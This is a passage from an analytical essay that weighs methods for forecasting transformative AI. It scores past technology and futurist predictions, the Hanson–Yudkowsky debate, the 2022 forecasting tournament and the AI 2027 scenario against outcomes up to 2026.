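Nordhaus estimated how far away the explosion was by extending the two positive trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share was roughly 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about (80 − 40) ÷ 0.47 = 85 years, or in 2100. The share of computers and software in all capital would take more than a century to reach 80%. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near".

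That conclusion assumes the causes of these trends stay the same. AI that suddenly became able to do most jobs would break the trends, and their course before 2015 contains almost no information about when that might happen. As Trammell and Korinek warned, an intelligence explosion that began in research would also show up late in such statistics. The tests are therefore better at detecting gradual automation of production than at ruling out an intelligence explosion.

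One of Nordhaus's negative results may not count against an explosion. He expected capital to rise faster than output but found that it had not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that each machine would eventually produce more, so capital would fall relative to output. Economists who agree on the general theory can disagree about which result would support it, so they need to settle this before looking at the data.

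The Stanford researchers track 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. For each one, they fit a trend to data that usually runs from 1997 to 2019, and simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010. A value above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. If the flat trend were correct, about 0.6 of the 12 would fall in the strong category by chance, and 1.8 in the mild category.

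The excess is less significant than it looks. Several indicators overlap, so they tend to rise together. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, were already rising before 2019 and have continued to rise. Because the comparison is with a flat trend after 2010, an old trend that continues at the same pace can count as strong evidence. Output and productivity, which would show an explosion most directly, were growing at their usual rates. Real interest rates were rated neutral in an earlier version and had recently been changed to mild evidence. They should rise if people expect to be much richer, but heavier government borrowing could also raise them.

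## What earlier technology forecasts show about which methods work

People have published technology forecasts for well over a century, and researchers have scored some of them. The scores can show whether expert judgment or trend extrapolation has been more accurate, and how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. They cannot confirm or refute a framework for transformative AI, because the forecasts cover many technologies besides AI, including lasers, weapons and solar panels.

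Forecasts of transformative AI often look decades ahead, but few of the scored forecasts do. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, say that long-range technology forecasts have almost never been assessed. They cite one study in which forecasts of more than 20 years were so rare that it discarded them as outliers.

### How often predictions came true

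*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the relevant field did not help at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

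In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each prediction on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this difference to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to follow.

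Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. If they had given each item a 92.5% chance and 45% of the items arrived, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.47. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

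It is harder to say whether 45% is a good hit rate, because a forecaster can reach almost any hit rate by choosing bolder or safer predictions. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so there is no baseline.

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy among military forecasts. They collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

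The standard was generous, since a technology counted if any advanced country had tested and qualified it, sold it, or used it even experimentally. Many of the statements also look safer than Kahn and Wiener's, such as the forecast that a mortar round would be precision-guided. Accuracy rose to 81% when Kott and Perconti instead counted every statement that scored at least half, and to 89% when they counted every statement that pointed to a promising line of research.

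The results of one small study can be compared with chance. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 cases are too few to say how much.

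### Whether the method made a difference

Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy now called BryceTech, led the largest attempts to compare methods. The first, for the US Department of Defense in 2012, found 2,092 technology forecasts precise enough to check and verified the outcomes of 1,055. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts were best for predicting whether something would happen, while trend-based forecasts were best for predicting when it would happen.

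*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of the study's forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of its longer-range forecasts did.

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins's team could verify 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1991 and 2009. Of the 435 forecasts,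 152 (35%) succeeded. The last column of the table leaves out 12 outliers that Mullins removed.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 67% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 69% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 33% |

Trends did best again, but the table is weaker evidence about methods than it appears. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. All the numerical tr forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 20% for agriculture, 42% for city populations and 68% for space technology. Success rates therefore varied more between documents that used the same method than between the best and worst methods in the table. The subjects also differed, since city populations change slowly,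 whereas the 1964 experts were often predicting inventions.

Expert opinion succeeded less often than the 21% expected from random guessing, so the results do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and failing to show this is not evidence that the method was better.

The 2018 results also contradict the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. Because the earlier finding reversed in a different sample, it is a poor basis for deciding whom to trust about AI.

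The success rate in the 2018 sample also did not fall with range. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the window for counting a forecast as a success grows in proportion to its range, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year one. Errors could therefore triple between those ranges without lowering the success rate.

### Why two reviews of futurists disagree

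Reviewers who score famous futurists have reached opposite verdicts. In 2022 Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb's staff searched 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and rated each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

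| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate with them counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, rates the three novelists' predictions as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was impressed by Asimov's 1964 prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky argues that if novelists' casual predictions come true about half the time, careful forecasts of transformative AI deserve to be taken seriously.

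The engineer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that 7% of Ray Kurzweil's were correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. Luu also counts near misses as wrong, but the last column of the table shows that this alone would not lower the novelists' score to 10%. Luu takes predictions exactly as written and does not score those that could not turn out false. Arb gave full credit for a prediction that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have left out. Arb also had to assume a date for most of the predictions, because the writers had not given one.

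Kurzweil's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. Admirers say he got 127 of 147 predictions (86%) right or nearly right. Luu checked the list they cited and counted 4 right out of 59. Volunteers on LessWrong rated another set, 105 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that "false or weakly false" ratings outnumbered "true or weakly true" ones by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

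In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten of them matched predictions in Arb's data, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb's human scorers, who used the same scale. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a difference of a few percentage points between two futurists' scores means little.

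Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, while Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a particular futurist. A 40% hit rate could be high enough to show that people can make such predictions, but too low to justify relying on the futurist who made them.

Luu's explanation of why predictions failed is more useful than the hit rates. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not accelerating. In 1998 Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly inferred that homes would have many of them.

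Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their field made better predictions. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, for example, foresaw how important the web browser would become. But Wise found no benefit from specialised expertise, and Wise's evidence is stronger on this point because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets with a method that needs less expertise, mostly betting against other people's extravagant claims. That method would miss a real transformation until it was nearly certain.

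### Trend models and how their errors grow

Trend models avoid many of these scoring problems, because a predicted cost is either close to the actual cost or not. Two simple ones have become standard:

- **Moore's law**, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.
- **Wright's law** holds that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

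In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of data for each technology. Wright's law predicted best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the known data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

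Wright's law and Moore's law did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, the kind of steady decline that Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law predicts too high or too low, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

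Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production, would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. AI forecasters face the same choice, because extending METR's time horizons by date is like using Moore's law, and extending them by the amount of computing power that companies use is closer to Wright's law. If companies stopped increasing their spending, the first method would predict continued progress and the second a slowdown. The record of the 62 technologies gives little help in choosing between the methods, because production of those technologies rarely fell much.

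Errors grow quickly as forecasts extend further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected an error of about a factor of 2 for 2020, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents, and more than a factor of 5 for 2030, giving 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for the size of such errors. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks do not cancel out, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is

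K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the square root comes from accumulated future shocks, and the second comes from the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the trend. The second term matters more in long-range forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond's 37 years of data on DRAM, a type of computer memory, give a trend of −0.45 a year, which means that the cost fell by about 36% annually. K is 0.38 and m is 36. A 95% range for the cost ten years ahead takes four steps:

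1. The square root of 10 + 100/36 is 3.57.
2. Multiplying by 0.38 gives a typical error of 1.36 on the logarithmic scale.
3. Multiplying by 2.03, the value for a 95% range with this much data, gives 2.76.
4. Converting back from logarithms, e^2.76 is about 16, so the cost could be 16 times higher or lower than the central forecast.

The table sets the present cost at 100. The last column shows how many years of normal progress the error is worth.

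| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | Years ahead of or behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 29 to 139 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.7 to 66 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.07 to 18 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 to 0.9 | 9.6 |

Under this forecast, the cost of DRAM will almost certainly fall by more than 80% in ten years, but it could reach any particular level about six years early or late. This range is slightly too narrow because shocks to DRAM's cost tended to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the factor of 16 to 22.

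A short history makes the forecast range much wider. With only six yearly changes instead of 36, the factor at five years would be 19 instead of 6. METR's series of time horizons from 2019 to 2025 covers about six years. Measuring more AI models within those years helps estimate the size of the shocks, but testing whether the trend itself is right requires more years of data.

### Experts against trend models

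Experts' record on the cost of American nuclear power is a reason for caution about relying on them. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* also did poorly with its lists of breakthrough technologies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to new science, and recommends watching which components, such as computer chips, are already improving rapidly.

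In 2021, Meng, Way and colleagues made the most direct comparison of expert surveys and trend models. They checked forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, some from surveys and some from Moore's and Wright's laws, against the actual costs in 2019. The trend models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. The experts tended to give narrower ranges than the models.

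Complicated models can do worse than simple trends. In 2022, Way and colleagues reviewed 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s from large models of energy and the economy. The projected fall in costs averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Modelling causes in detail does not guarantee a better forecast, which is a reason for caution about models of AI progress with dozens of parameters.

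Forecasters often adjust a model's output using their own judgement, as Lifland did with the AI Futures Model. Mullins cites a 1983 study in which such adjustments made quantitative forecasts less accurate. Lifland adjusted for a specific factor that the model left out, which is a better reason than a general feeling that the number was too low. Even so, forecasters should publish their forecasts both with and without the adjustment so that others can score its effect separately.

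### How far the lessons apply to AI

The trend models' good record comes from a selected group of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole history, including the years the backtest was supposed to treat as unknown. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known that solar power belonged in the group and nuclear power did not. Technologies that failed early may never have had a cost series to include.

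Selection affects the lists of predictions too. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their rigour, and Mullins could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts. The reviews of futurists cover people who became famous. Muehlhauser later surveyed the whole subject, and Karnofsky reports that they have mainly concluded so far that the record is hard to judge. The evidence is therefore too weak to justify cutting the probabilities in long-range forecasts by a precise amount, such as half.

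The evidence from cost curves applies best to the parts of an AI forecast that resemble them, such as the price of computing power. For these, a trend with a realistic error range is a better starting point than an expert's guess. But transformative AI is an event, so a forecaster who dates it from a trend must also decide what level the trend has to reach. Dixon's phone lines show that someone can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about what it will lead to. In the AI Futures Model, the forecaster has to guess how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, and the data on the 62 technologies don't help with that guess.

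Forecasts of AI's effects should have wider ranges than forecasts of its abilities. Wise found that people predicted technologies more accurately than the consequences of those technologies, and in Mullins's sample only 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of technology forecasts. The median economist's 80% range of 1 to 7% for growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress may therefore be too narrow at both ends.

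These studies score the predictions people made and leave out the technologies that nobody predicted, so their low hit rates don't show that the future usually changes less than forecasters expect. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a profound limitation of their own work, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon can suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives. The solar projections also erred by expecting too little change. A sceptic about transformative AI can fairly use this record to doubt a confident arrival date, but not to conclude that the technology will arrive later than forecast.

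## Scoring the record of AI forecasts since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate is old enough to check against events, and since 2022 researchers have scored hundreds of forecasters on short-range questions about AI. Nearly all of these scores are for people rather than frameworks, so a reader deciding how far to trust a framework has to separate the predictions that follow from it from those its supporters made for other reasons.

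For example, Hanson thought in 2008 that Cyc was a promising route to machine intelligence. Cyc is a database of facts about the world, entered by hand, that a program can reason from. Hanson was wrong, but growth economics, the framework he used, does not imply that such a database would work. Another economist could have used it and dismissed Cyc.

A reader can score a framework in four steps:

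1. Choose one source that someone wrote before the outcomes were clear, and list the predictions in it on which the rival views differ. Using a single source makes it harder to pick only the hits.
2. Keep the predictions that anyone who accepted the framework would have had to make.
3. For each one, ask which view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. This is a rough comparison of likelihoods for forecasters who gave no probabilities.
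4. If several predictions rest on the same belief, count them once.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, scores the two men in much this way but doesn't separate their frameworks from their other opinions. ("FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap by one AI far beyond everything else.) The reviewer used a single document containing the 2008 posts, a 2011 in-person debate and later papers up to 2013.

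### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with random symbols, almost none of its apparent knowledge would remain. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong form, and today's language models use nothing from it.

One commenter thought Hanson admired Cyc because he expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill, and that the success of general-purpose neural networks should therefore have surprised him. If so, his mistake about Cyc was partly due to his framework, which also led him to expect progress from many small, specialised innovations.

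Hanson also thought machine intelligence was slightly more likely to come first from emulating human brains than from hand-written AI. Yudkowsky expected AI first, and AI is now far ahead. Hanson gave AI a chance of just under half, so even if Yudkowsky had been certain, the outcome could favour him by little more than two to one. Growth economics does not specify which technology comes first, so the result barely helps in judging between the frameworks.

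### Sharing between AI systems

If AI systems can easily use each other's knowledge and improvements, growth will spread through the economy; otherwise, one system has a better chance of pulling ahead. Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult because two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as most technologies do, which would make sharing easier.

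The reviewer scored this point for Hanson. Almost all leading systems are now neural networks, and most use one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text. Engineers can also attach a trained image network to a trained language model, or combine two related image generators by averaging their internal numbers.

Several commenters would have scored the part about learned knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. Averaging two networks works only if they had the same starting point and early training. Companies also mostly train new models from scratch, which would have surprised someone who believed Hanson. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. This part of the call is close to even, because companies now use such synthetic data widely and knowledge does pass between models, but as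 text rather than as the ready-made concepts the two men discussed.

The evidence that improvements spread has become stronger. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems. The statement includes figures for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a Chinese report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o scored 127. Five months after o1 appeared, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly 8 points higher than its predecessor, again with no improvement in pretraining. The advance did not stay at OpenAI,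 whether Anthropic copied the method or found it independently.

### Computing power, algorithms and human knowledge

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson thought that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

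The reviewer sided with Hanson and thought this call more important than the one about Cyc. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, combined known methods with graphics chips that made a much larger network practical. According to figures in the comments, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used per training run grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied less than 30% of the combined gain. One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have got further with modern methods and their own chips than with modern chips alone, and the reviewer would probably have chosen the methods too.

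Kaplan's statement favours Yudkowsky because it attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This would have surprised anyone who accepted Hanson's 2011 view that new architecture deserved "only small credit" for recent successes.

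The record still counts against Yudkowsky's belief that AI could do without large amounts of computing. A desktop from 2008 that performed a hundred billion operations a second would need about 32 million years to perform 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky's estimate was for running a mind, which takes much less computing than training one, but he also denied that building one required great computing power. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

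No one can cleanly divide the credit between computing and algorithms either, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. At about 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed 6 times as much computing to match the transformer. At 10^17 it needed 28 times as much, and an extrapolation to the scale of the first transformers in 2017 gives 91 times. Without growth in computing, the transformer would have looked like a much smaller advance.

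The word "algorithmic" also covers several kinds of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, but estimates falls of 16- to 60-fold when it includes later stages of training and looks at the most efficient recent models. Some of the progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public data sets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

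That result bears on the last of the main calls, whether AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. Hanson thought this knowledge was essential, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could quickly recreate or surpass it. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support because it learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. The reviewer gave more weight to language models, which learn from a large part of everything people have written, but declined to name a winner.

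Patel and Han's experiment supports Hanson's view a little. Part of the improvement in data came from collecting more human writing, but part came from clever filtering, which is a kind of algorithm. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, and point out that better designs made large-scale training possible. Reinforcement learning lets models learn from solving problems as well as from imitating people, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

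### From the two men to their frameworks

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, but that a reasonable person could put the result anywhere from a tie to a large win for Hanson. The table shows how the total might change if a reader scores the frameworks rather than the two men and uses the later evidence. The odds are illustrative, since neither man gave probabilities for most of these predictions.

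| Yudkowsky's prediction | Odds for the men, 2023 | Odds for the frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc will not work | 4 to 1 for Yudkowsky | Left out |
| AI will come before brain emulation | 1.5 to 1 for Yudkowsky | Left out |
| AI systems will not easily share knowledge | 2 to 1 for Hanson | 2 to 1 for Hanson, counted together with improvements |
| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | 3 to 1 for Hanson | Counted together with knowledge |
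| Algorithms will matter far more than computing | 3 to 1 for Hanson | Even |
| Human knowledge will matter little | 1.25 to 1 for Hanson | 1.25 to 1 for Hanson |
| All together | 3.75 to 1 for Hanson | 2.5 to 1 for Hanson |

A reader who started out undecided would now give Hanson's framework a probability of 71%. If that reader counted half of the mistake about Cyc against the framework, at odds of 2 to 1, its lead would shrink to 1.25 to 1, or 56%. The record therefore gives growth economics a modest advantage at most, and only on whether progress spreads between companies, not on whether AI research can speed itself up.

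Scoring a different set of predictions could change the result again. One commenter thought only a few matters were already clear: Yudkowsky had the advantage on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson on the importance of computing, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

Yudkowsky has since recalled arguing in the debate that general designs would work across many fields, since people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the document for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did write that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but not that its design would be simple. Crediting the recalled version would reward a prediction that became precise only after the outcome.

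### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner test, because its participants gave probabilities. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the outcomes of four questions about AI:

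| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

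The experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is valid only if the questions were independent. They plainly were not, since anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four. Treating them as a single question and taking the geometric mean of the ratios gives about 2.8 to 1.

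Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions, partly because experts did worse than superforecasters on topics other than AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters' forecast, and both were far too high. Experts may simply expect their own field to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their success on AI is therefore weak evidence for any theory of how AI develops.

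Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas. A framework should at least outperform these formulas before its causal theory gets credit.

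### A survey and a scenario for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
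| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents might have tripled that, but they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

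People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test results and disagree about what the results mean. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, largely because Erdil considers the tests a poorer guide to it. Even perfect forecasts of test results would not show which of them has the better model.

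*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, comes closer to testing one framework. It describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of events with the scenario's. For example, in the scenario a leading company's value rises from about $300 billion to $500 billion in roughly two months. OpenAI's value took about six months to rise that much, a third of the predicted pace.

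In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised it to about 75%. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66%, while treating each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

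In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends at 32 months. Dividing those figures by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At a pace of 0.75, it would run from August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, so they preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the lower pace.

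This calculation assumes that the takeoff will happen, the part of the scenario that depends most on its framework. The predictions for 2025 mostly concern test scores, revenue and computing, and someone who rejected an intelligence explosion could have made many of them by extending trends. The prediction closest to the theory, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The AI Futures Project later suggested that this had made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year.

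Forecasters who grade themselves can also be generous. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't find especially heavy use of either, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently. Their judgment is reasonable, but a critic might have marked the prediction wrong. Outside graders who set the scoring rules in advance would have produced a more persuasive score.

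### Who came closest by late 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18. Todd also rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

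Todd's own forecasts were much too low. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its index to April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose by 90%. Todd had also misread low scores. When scores on a test are still low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%,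 so steady improvement looks slow and then sudden. Both mistakes concern how to extend a trend, and forecasters using any framework could have made them.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of the prize problems by the end of 2027, reports that it seems to have done so in September 2026. The result favours the more optimistic experts on LEAP's question about the same problems.

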